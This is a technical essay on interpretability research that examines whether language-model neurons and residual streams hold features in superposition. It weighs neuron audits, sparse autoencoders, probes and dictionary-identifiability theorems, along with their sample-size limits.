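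This is the most informative experiment in the essay because it tests the usual account's prediction that unrelated features will share neurons when neurons are scarce. But it examines neurons one at a time, so it can miss features represented by combinations of neurons. For example, a layer with one broad car neuron may still distinguish vans from sports cars through such combinations, in which case it holds more features than the neuron labels suggest.

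The claim about language models rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In this and many other current models, an MLP neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata calls these two ends "poles" and counts them separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, but it succeeded for very few of them.

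Part of the difference comes from how the auditors decide what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Another neuron, which responds to the Titanic, seemed to have several other jobs. In many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" came next, which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text.

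Cammarata concedes that the percentages shift with the threshold for counting weak activations. The proposed links between topics are plausible, but they were suggested after the fact. An ingenious investigator can find a link between almost any two topics, so the fair test is whether the link predicts responses to inputs that nobody has tried yet.

### Testing neurons by what they do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The model is a mixture of experts: its MLP layers consist of many blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most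 neurons had either one computational role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave it to a second model. Using only the description, that model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token simulation of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The second model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

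The simulation result is the most impressive of the three because it tests how strongly the neuron fires and whether that affects the model. Random text is an easy contrast, so a description that mentions Colorado will pass that comparison even if it misses half of what the neuron does. A good description can also list several roles, so predicting a neuron's activity doesn't show that it has only one. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

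*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the first forum post by a little-known outside group, checked the sparsity figure. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total.

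Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Both groups are measuring real trends, but anyone trying to follow a computation by hand has to deal with the number of neurons, which is large and growing.

Other work supports using neurons as a unit of analysis without claiming that superposition is absent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

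Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of a Gospel. Its inputs make it look clearly polysemantic, but it promotes the token "John" on both kinds of prompt. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different inputs, which is how superposition of sparse features would normally look.

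### Residual stream and MLP neurons

The evidence so far suggests that some parts of a network are in superposition and others aren't. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that we should expect this in models that use most of their capacity. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than it saved. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting trained weights into components finds fewer live components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. These arguments rest on what would be efficient and on the results of one method, so they give us reason to expect this pattern but don't amount to a measurement of it.

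Counting neurons supports the view that the residual stream is in superposition. In a deep model, far more MLP neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If most of those neurons write distinct features, the features' directions must overlap. Finding that neurons each represent a single feature would therefore strengthen the case for superposition in the stream. The neuron count is an upper limit on how many of these features the stream holds, because several neurons may write the same feature and later layers may erase what earlier ones wrote.

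The second half is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's figures than it first appears. A neuron writes to the stream along a fixed vector, forwards when its activation is positive and backwards when it is negative. If its two poles represent unrelated features, the neuron carries them in opposite directions, as in the toy layer h = f1 − f2. This is superposition by the definition used here, provided the two features rarely occur together. A layer in which every pole represented a different feature would hold two features per neuron and still be easy to interpret, since the sign of each activation would show which feature is present. Cammarata disputes the arbitrary packing of unrelated features across many neurons, but a layer without such packing can still hold more features than neurons.

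### What the critics said

The news summary relays several replies to Cammarata that MIT Technology Review collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University saw little more than a hunch in the essay and thought it left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside leading models that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports Nanda's objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

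Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Someone could accurately label 90% of a network's parts and still not explain how the network works. Cammarata has since said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This is a substantial concession, because the case for superposition in MLP layers depends on those combinations.

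### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Researchers can test directly whether neurons share work in a small network with known features. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) examined a network in which 50 neurons had seemed to share the work of computing 100 ReLUs (Braun and colleagues, 2025), and traced the apparent advantage to the network's design.

The design added a linear term to what the network had to compute, so that the target for output i was in effect

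yi = ReLU(xi) + Σ Mij·xj, summed over the inputs j,

where M is a fixed table of numbers. A network can lower its loss by approximating the second term, without computing a single extra ReLU. Shi and colleagues note that the papers in this dispute share a senior author, so the correction came partly from within the original team.

When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network without M, its neurons shared the computation only if the loss was the fourth power of the error. With squared error, the network dropped half the functions. The reason may be that dropping a function causes one large error, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones. An error of 1 adds as much to a squared loss as 25 errors of 0.2. With the fourth power, the large error still adds 1, but the 25 small ones add only 0.04 in total.

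So a trained network can compute more functions than it has neurons, at least when the loss punishes large errors heavily. Language models train on a third loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, and the experiments don't show which of the two networks they resemble.

### What a decisive test needs

Researchers could agree on every measurement above and still disagree about whether a layer is in superposition, because they count features differently. Shi and colleagues define a quantity, the packing degree, that makes the choices behind a count explicit. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets both the overlap and recoverability conditions, divided by m. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it could in perpendicular directions. To measure it, an investigator has to specify the list of features, the class of decoders,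 the error tolerance and the inputs the test will cover.

An investigator who lists the features before looking at the activations can't redefine a feature to fit what a neuron does. The choice of list can still make the test trivial. If the features are the 4,096 possible input tokens of Anthropic's small model, a decoder that picks the nearest embedding identifies every token from 256 numbers, as long as no two embeddings coincide. The packing degree at the embedding is then 16. But only one token is active at a time, so this doesn't show whether later layers can keep many features apart at once.

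The class of decoders matters just as much. In the layer h = f1 − f2, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder when the features are rare, and 0 with a linear decoder at any tolerance that requires an R² above 1/2. If the features are uncorrelated, their R² values under linear decoders can add up to at most m, the number of coordinates in h, because each feature needs some variation of its own in h. At a width of 256 and a required R² of 0.95, at most 269 uncorrelated features can pass, however sparse they are. If 1,000 properties pass, many of them must predict one another, as "the text is in French" and "the text contains French articles" do. A convincing test therefore needs a decoder with a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, and a list without near-duplicates.

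The tolerance determines which failures go unnoticed. Even if average loss is allowed to rise by only 2.9%, a feature that matters on one input in 100,000 could disappear entirely without pushing the loss past that limit.

All of this assumes that features are directions, and Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives reasons for caution. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that made the model perform a different task at each of four lengths. In the additive model, lengthening a vector should only strengthen its feature. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt had to search for these vectors, and they may lie outside anything that ordinary text produces, so naturally occurring features may still be directions. But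 the results do show that a packing degree measured on ordinary text may not hold once an investigator modifies the activations.

An investigator could use the same feature list, decoder class and tolerance to compare the two places that Linsefors distinguishes, the residual stream and the MLP neurons. Suppose that a model has a residual stream of width 4,096 and 16,384 neurons in each MLP layer, and that 12,000 uncorrelated features pass the test in both. The packing degree in the stream is then at least 2.9, so the stream is in superposition. The measured value for the neurons is 0.73, which is below 1, as Linsefors would predict. But this is only a lower bound, and a longer feature list could still raise it above 1.

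## What a set of samples can determine

To measure a packing degree, an investigator needs a list of features. Without one, the investigator has to work out the feature directions from the sample. If the layer holds more than m features, methods that use only linear algebra can't find them all from any sample, but sparse features leave patterns in the sample that other methods can use.

### The rank limit

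The rank of a set of vectors is the largest number of them that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A sample of n vectors with m entries each has rank at most min(n, m). The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions. Recording one residual stream vector from each of 1,000 prompts therefore gives at most 1,000 independent directions. Recording vectors from a billion tokens gives at most 2,304, and adding more text doesn't raise that limit.

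If this layer holds 10,000 features, each input has 10,000 unknown feature values, but its activation vector gives only 2,304 equations, one for each coordinate. Even an investigator who knew all the feature directions would have 7,696 fewer equations than unknowns for each input. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because each one adds to the shortfall.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise such data. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Because its directions are all perpendicular, PCA cannot give each of d features its own direction when d exceeds m.

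PCA can fail to find the feature directions even when a layer has as many dimensions as features. In the earlier two-dimensional layer, "the reader is a child" has direction (1, 0) and "the text is about animals" has direction (0.6, 0.8). If the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally, PCA returns the directions (2, 1) and (1, −2), neither of which is a feature direction. It returns (2, 1) because the activations vary most along that direction, which lies halfway between the two feature directions.

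### Why covariance leaves the directions open

PCA uses only the covariance matrix, an m-by-m table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix of h is WWᵀ. Now take any d-by-d rotation matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The dictionary WQ gives

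(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so it fits the covariance exactly as well as the true dictionary does. In the example, rotating by 45 degrees turns the two true directions into multiples of the two that PCA found.

There are infinitely many such rotations, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of WWᵀ. The covariance matrix has too few entries to determine the directions. For a width of 2,304, it has about 2.7 million distinct entries, but specifying 10,000 directions takes 23 million numbers.

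If the feature values follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the mean and covariance of h determine its whole distribution, so no other statistic can distinguish W from WQ (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013, *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*).

### What higher moments add

Sparse features are far from Gaussian. If a feature is 1 or −1, with equal probability, on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance) is 100, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the features are statistically independent and looks for them by searching for directions in which the data are especially non-Gaussian.

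Suppose two features of this kind have perpendicular directions, and we project h onto a direction at an angle θ from the first. The variance of the projection is the same at every angle. The fourth cumulant, which is the average fourth power minus its value for a Gaussian of the same variance, is proportional to cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ. This sum is 1 along each feature direction and 1/2 midway between them, so the fourth cumulant identifies the feature directions, which the covariance does not determine.

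Overcomplete ICA extends this approach to more than m features, though it may need a different cumulant. For three equally variable features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, the fourth cumulant is the same in every direction, so it doesn't reveal the features' directions. But if the features are rare and never negative, the third cumulant, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, is proportional to cos 3θ, where θ is the angle from one of the features. It therefore peaks at exactly the three feature directions, and a sample of rank 2 can reveal three features.

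This is difficult in practice, partly because a layer of width 2,304 has more than a trillion distinct fourth moments to estimate. A bigger obstacle is that the overcomplete algorithms that Arora, Ge and Moitra review require any four features to be active independently of each other. Features of language often aren't independent. For example, a text in French nearly always contains French articles.

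### How sparsity identifies more than m directions

Sparsity can take the place of full independence. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation vector is a multiple of one feature direction. Three features in a plane then produce points on three lines through the origin, which can be counted on a plot. Similarly, 10,000 features in 2,304 dimensions produce 10,000 lines, even though the rank is only 2,304.

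If two features are active at a time, each sample is a vector in the plane of two feature directions. Any two vectors share a plane, but a third would almost never fall in it by chance, so three samples in one plane are good evidence that all three mix the same two features. The plane for "child" and "animals" meets the plane for "child" and "tax law" in a single line, which is the direction of "child". With k active features, k + 1 samples that mix the same k features reveal a k-dimensional subspace, and the intersections of these subspaces give the individual directions.

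*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) turned this idea into theorems. The theorems assume the spark condition, which requires that two different lists of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same h. Equivalently, any 2k feature directions must be linearly independent. The three directions in a plane satisfy this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

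The theorems show that, with enough suitable samples, any dictionary of d directions that reproduces the samples with k-sparse combinations is the true one, apart from order, sign and scale, so the directions are identifiable. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every choice of directions meets the spark condition if the width is at least 2k. A width of 2,304 therefore allows up to 1,152 active features per sample.

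The number of samples is a much greater obstacle. The argument requires k + 1 samples for each group of k features, and d features form C(d, k) = d!/(k!(d − k)!) such groups. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein reached this count in 2006, but their theorem covers only rival dictionaries that also meet the spark condition, and it places further restrictions on the feature values. Hillar and Sommer dropped those restrictions. Garfinkle and Hillar then allowed noise in the samples and showed that the error in the recovered directions grows only in proportion to the noise.

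Arora, Ge and Moitra designed an algorithm that doesn't need samples from every group. It first takes the dot product of each pair of samples. The product is usually large if the two samples share an active feature, and small if they don't, because it then contains only the small overlaps between different directions. The algorithm uses this test to find a cluster for each feature, made up of the samples in which that feature is active. A sample with k active features therefore belongs to k clusters. The samples in a cluster vary most along the direction of their shared feature, so the algorithm can estimate that direction from the cluster and then refine the estimate.

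| Result | What it covers | Sufficient samples | With d = 10,000 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | Rival dictionaries that also meet the spark condition | (k + 1)·C(d, k) | 7×10^11 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random feature values | Any rival dictionary of size d | (k + 1)·C(d, k) | 7×10^11 |
| Hillar and Sommer, one list of feature values for all W | Every W that meets the spark condition | k·C(d, k)² | 8×10^22 |
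| Garfinkle and Hillar | Noisy samples | d(k − 1)·C(d, k) + d | 3×10^15 |
| Arora and colleagues | A practical algorithm, under stricter conditions | order of (d²/k² + dk²)·log d | 10^8, times a constant |

With 10 active features instead of three, Hillar and Sommer's smaller count rises to about 3×10^34, far more tokens than anyone could collect. But these counts are sufficient, not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data. The minimum is much lower. If there are no more samples than the d latents, a dictionary can copy each sample into its own latent and fit perfectly, so uniqueness needs more than d samples.

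The conditions of the faster algorithm are hard to meet at realistic sizes. If the largest overlap between two directions in m dimensions is μ/√m, the algorithm tolerates at most about √m/(μ·log m) active features, multiplied by a small constant. For 10,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ is about 6, so the limit is about one active feature even before multiplying by the constant. The theorem also requires all features to be active about equally often. It is useful mainly for showing that the number of samples need not grow very rapidly with the number of active features, k.

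All these results also depend on the size of the dictionary, which an investigator has to guess. Garfinkle and Hillar show that the further the guess exceeds the true number of features, the fewer features the dictionary is guaranteed to contain. Suppose that there are 1,000 features, and that each appears in five of the groups that the sample covers. Their theorem guarantees that a dictionary with 1,050 latents contains at least 800 of the features. Each latent beyond the first 1,000 lowers the guaranteed number by four, so an investigator who chooses 1,250 latents to be safe has no guarantee of recovering any features.

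### Do sparse autoencoders find the identifiable directions?

A dictionary can be identifiable even if the usual method, training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), doesn't find it. An SAE computes its latents from an activation vector h in one step, as z = σ(E·h + b), and reconstructs h as D·z. The function σ, such as ReLU, sets many latents to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the bias b to reduce the squared reconstruction error. To keep z sparse, it either adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents or keeps only the k largest (a TopK SAE).

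Without sparsity, low reconstruction error is little evidence that an SAE has found a layer's features. An SAE could give each coordinate of h two latents, such as ReLU(h1) and ReLU(−h1) for the first. Subtracting the second latent from the first gives exactly h1, so 4,608 latents would perfectly reconstruct every vector in a 2,304-dimensional layer, whatever the layer's features were.

A sparsity penalty rules this out but can favour other wrong answers. An SAE can rebuild the vector for a child's question about animals from either the two true directions or a single latent along (2, 1). If all directions have length 1, the penalty is 2 with the true directions and 1.79 with the single latent. If children often ask about animals, an SAE with a spare latent can therefore lower its loss by using that latent for the combination, however large the sample is.

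*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) shows how rare such combinations must be for its guarantee to hold. For every pair of features, the share of one feature's occurrences in which the other is also active must be far below 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features the threshold is 1%, so the theorem wouldn't apply if even 1% of children's questions were about animals. The theorem also requires a small, fixed number of active features and nearly perpendicular directions. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√d.

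Even then, uniqueness holds only for the smallest dictionary. A larger one may split a feature into several parts that add up to the original direction. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for "scientist" that is replaced by latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the SAE grows. Chen and colleagues' definition allows such splitting, so their theorem doesn't determine which level of detail the network uses.

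Chen and colleagues also prove that one training method finds all the features. The method adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. The proof assumes random feature directions, features that are about equally common, and an extremely wide SAE. With three active features and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, it requires about a million latents per feature, though three per feature were enough in the experiments. The proof treats each latent as if it were trained alone. In real training, once one latent has learned a feature, training pushes the others less strongly toward it.

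*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that SAEs generally fail to recover the features unless these are extremely sparse. Let f be the list of true feature values, z the SAE's estimate of it, and W the matrix whose columns are the true feature directions. An SAE with the true directions has a loss of |W(f − z)|², but the error in the feature values is |f − z|². With 10,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, there is a space of at least 7,696 dimensions in which an error f − z does not affect the loss.

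One of their examples has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first. The SAE's directions are correct, and no decoder could do better from this vector, because the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector. The example shows that the layer has lost information, not that SAEs are defective.

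Cui and colleagues' positive result is that the true dictionary is the only optimum when each feature is almost always inactive, the number of latents equals d, and no two directions have a positive overlap. But a layer of width m can hold at most 2m directions without positive overlaps, so the theorem covers no more than 4,608 features in a layer of width 2,304.

### Wrong dictionaries and stuck training

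*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies very sparse data, where usually at most one feature is active. In this limit, an SAE has zero loss if it reconstructs each feature direction when it appears alone. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries do this, and some contain none of the true directions.

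Training can also get stuck before reaching zero loss. In a two-dimensional example with perpendicular features, one latent responds to both features and the other never fires. The SAE outputs (0.5, 0.5) for each feature, with a total squared error of 1, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist for every grouping of the features that an encoder can implement, provided at least one group has two or more features.

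They also measured how often this matters, using synthetic data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was inactive at least 99% of the time, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the feature's direction. The TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features. An SAE with a plain ReLU recovered none, and its best cosine similarity for each feature averaged only 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions.

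The results depended heavily on the choice of SAE, although the data fitted the linear model perfectly. Even the best SAEs missed about one feature in seven. The ReLU score may be too low, because the encoder weights are a readout and don't have to point along the feature's direction, but this is unlikely to explain a score so close to chance.

An investigator can also use information from outside the layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) observes that the SAE objective concerns only one layer's activations and ignores the weights that produce and read them. A transcoder uses more context by predicting an MLP layer's output from the layer's input through a sparse set of latents.

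*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a transformer designed so that every MLP output is a sparse, non-negative combination of 8,192 fixed vectors. An SAE with 8,192 latents could therefore represent these combinations exactly. The transcoder still did better on every metric, at every sparsity level and with every sparsity method tested, although predicting the MLP's output from its input is harder than reconstructing the output from itself.

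Tang and colleagues found the opposite on their benchmark, where a transcoder recovered only 23.6% of the features. Unlike in the other test, the input and output were separate mixtures of the same feature values, so there was no MLP computation for the transcoder to learn from. Extra context seems to help when the features come from the computation under study.

Choosing the inputs can also help. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) for functions that add up one-dimensional responses, each to a different direction. Under certain conditions, someone who can query such a function at chosen points can identify more directions than there are dimensions, even if the answers are noisy. A fixed sample of activations doesn't allow such queries.

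### Finding directions that mean nothing

A small sample can hide real features, but it can also produce convincing evidence for features that don't exist. Linear probes are especially prone to these false positives. A probe for a yes-or-no property divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary, and a space with thousands of dimensions has so many possible boundaries that one may fit a small sample by chance.

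In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a theorem that gives the exact number of ways to divide a sample. It assumes that the n vectors are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments. A boundary through the origin can then produce

2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + ... + C(n − 1, m − 1)]

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings. This is all of them when n is at most m, and exactly half when n = 2m. Most probes also have a constant term, which acts as one extra dimension. In a plane, such a probe can fit all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on a line. For the corners of a square it can fit 14 of the 16, failing only when diagonally opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners don't.

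At a width of 2,304, a probe with a constant term can fit every labelling of 2,305 samples and half of all labellings of 4,610. With 5,000 samples, it can fit fewer than one in ten million. An investigator with 1,000 prompts could therefore label them by tossing a coin and still train a probe that gets every label right, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence for a feature in this case.

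The usual remedy is to test the probe on prompts not used to train it. The coin-toss probe would score about 50% on these. With 200 such prompts, the standard deviation of a chance score is about 3.5 percentage points, so a probe would be very unlikely to score 80% by luck.

Held-out prompts give less protection if they resemble the training prompts. A probe meant to detect nouns will do well on new sentences made of the same words if it has memorised which words are nouns. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 giving each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and training a second probe on these labels. If the second probe does nearly as well on held-out sentences as the first, the first probe's score may come from memorised words. By Cover's count, a probe on a layer of width 2,304 can fit arbitrary labels on more than 2,000 words, if each word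 has one fixed activation vector.

Both checks guard against overfitting, but a property can pass them even if the network did not learn to compute it. For example, a probe can read the AND of two features from a wide layer with random weights. Training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the probe's score is due to the network's training.

Searching through a dictionary carries the same risk. An investigator might search 16,000 latents for the one that correlates best with a label on 100 texts. Even if none of the latents is related to the label, the best correlation will be about 0.4, assuming that the latents are independent and roughly Gaussian. The investigator needs fresh texts to find out whether the selected latent is any better than the rest.

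### What rests on the sparsity assumption

The rank limit and Cover's count are facts about vectors, so they hold whatever a network represents. The rotation ambiguity arises whenever features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Identifying more than m directions from a sample always requires a further assumption about how the features occur, which for language models is usually sparsity. Shi and colleagues argue that an identification theorem applies to a real network only if its assumptions hold there, or if another theorem covers the ways in which they fail. Finding a latent with a recognisable label does not show that either condition is met.

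The assumptions are hard to check directly. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem gives a procedure for confirming that a dictionary is unique, but testing the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large dictionaries in general.

How meaningful a dictionary looks is also a poor guide to whether its sparse codes are right. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed small patches of natural images to half their size. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but its sparse codes were right. When the researchers compared the codes with the original patches, they recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding normally finds in images.

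A partial test of sparsity is to generate Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations and fit a second dictionary, of the same size and sparsity, to them. If it reconstructs these vectors as well as the first dictionary reconstructs the activations, covariance alone can explain the first dictionary's success. If it does worse, the activations have further structure, which may or may not consist of sparse features. For example, a dictionary would also do better on the activations of the small networks that stored individual training examples, with one latent for each memorised example.

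## Choosing the text and the dictionary size

Before fitting a dictionary, researchers choose the text to run through the network, the number of latents, and a rule that keeps most latents inactive on any one input. Each choice rules out some features, and a low reconstruction error is little help in identifying which ones.

### How the training rule selects features

The oldest of the common rules for training an SAE minimises

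|h − ĥ|² + λ·(z1 + z2 + ...),

where z1, z2 and so on are the latent values from the encoder, ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction of h, and λ sets the strength of the second term, the L1 penalty. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty must grow with their length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for free by making the values small and the directions long.

The L1 penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it shrinks the rest. Suppose only one feature is active, with value t, and a latent with value z points exactly along its direction. The loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = t − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature with a value of 2 comes out as 1.5, and a feature with a value of 0.4 comes out as 0. A feature that is always this weak never gets a latent, even if it is common.

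The TopK rule has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the k values it keeps. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 rule at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size. But TopK still drops a weak feature whenever k stronger ones are active.

A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay unchanged, while the penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. In the one-feature case, using the latent adds λ to the loss and leaving it off adds t², where t is the feature's value, so the feature keeps its full value if t is above √λ. Some shrinkage remains in practice. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that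 JumpReLU reconstructions of activations from Google's Gemma 2 models were about 10% shorter than the originals.

The number of latents also limits which features a dictionary can learn. If a dictionary has no latent for a feature that occurs on a fraction p of tokens with value t, the average squared error rises by about p·t², ignoring overlaps. Training therefore favours features that are common or strong. Omitting a feature with a value of 10 on one token in a million raises the error about as much as omitting a feature with a value of 1 on one token in 10,000.

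Extra latents don't always go to new features, either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy a curve, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by placing more latents around the circle, which may leave fewer for rarer features. Suppose a circular feature has strength 1, occurs on 1% of tokens, and can use one latent at a time. Going from 8 evenly spaced latents to 24 lowers the average error as much as using the 16 extra latents for 16 new features of strength 1 that each occur on one token in 36,000.

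Many latents in a large dictionary may also do nothing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents to the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In these dictionaries, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

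The definition of a dead latent doesn't distinguish a useless latent from one that represents a very rare feature. A perfect latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have about a 99% chance of being inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A rarely active latent also doesn't necessarily represent a rare feature. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, more than half of the latents were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them were active together on one input.

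### Features that the sample misses

A feature that occurs on a fraction q of tokens is absent from n independently drawn tokens with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn).

Shi and colleagues list two protocols for Gemma 2 2B that each train a dictionary on 500 million tokens. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, qn is 0.5, so the chance that it never occurs in the sample is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. There is a 30% chance that it occurs once and a 9% chance that it occurs more than once. An investigator would need about 3 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, one occurrence isn't enough to find the feature's direction, because the activation vector also contains every other feature active on that token.

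The number of features this rare depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of synthetic activations for testing SAEs, uses a power law for feature frequencies by default because the frequencies of concepts in natural data follow one. Suppose a layer has a billion features and the i-th most common is active on 1/i of tokens. About 21 features are then active on an average token. In 500 million independent tokens, about 330 million of the features are never active, and only the 5 million most common are expected to be active 100 times or more.

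These 330 million features hardly affect the average error because they make up less than 3% of the active features on a new token. A dictionary could therefore miss a third of this layer's features without clearly raising the reconstruction error. Testing on new text from the same source would not help much, since the missing features are just as rare there.

Rare features are even easier to miss in real text because their occurrences cluster in a few documents. A text about beekeeping mentions bees many times, while most texts never mention them. If the one-in-a-billion feature occurs 20 times on average in each document that has it, then 500 million tokens contain an average of 0.025 such documents, and the chance of missing the feature rises from 61%, the figure for independent tokens, to about 97.5%.

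Engels and colleagues measured reconstruction errors on about 247,000 activation vectors from only 300 stretches of text. That is a large sample for properties of individual words, but it is closer to a sample of 300 for properties that stay the same throughout a text, such as its language. A property found in one text in a thousand would have about a 74% chance of being absent from all 300.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of activations used in training. Reconstruction stopped improving with much less data than large projects now use, but separately trained dictionaries reproduced the same latents more reliably as the data grew. The layer with a billion features suggests that reconstruction levels off early partly because common features account for nearly all of the loss.

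An investigator who stops training when the loss settles may stop before the rarest latents have learned anything. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to settle grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of latents. With 16 times as many latents, training then takes only about 6 times as many tokens, so each latent gets less than half as much data. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue forever, since the data per latent would approach zero.

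### Which concepts had a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by looking for latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet was known to have. They gave the model a prompt naming a concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

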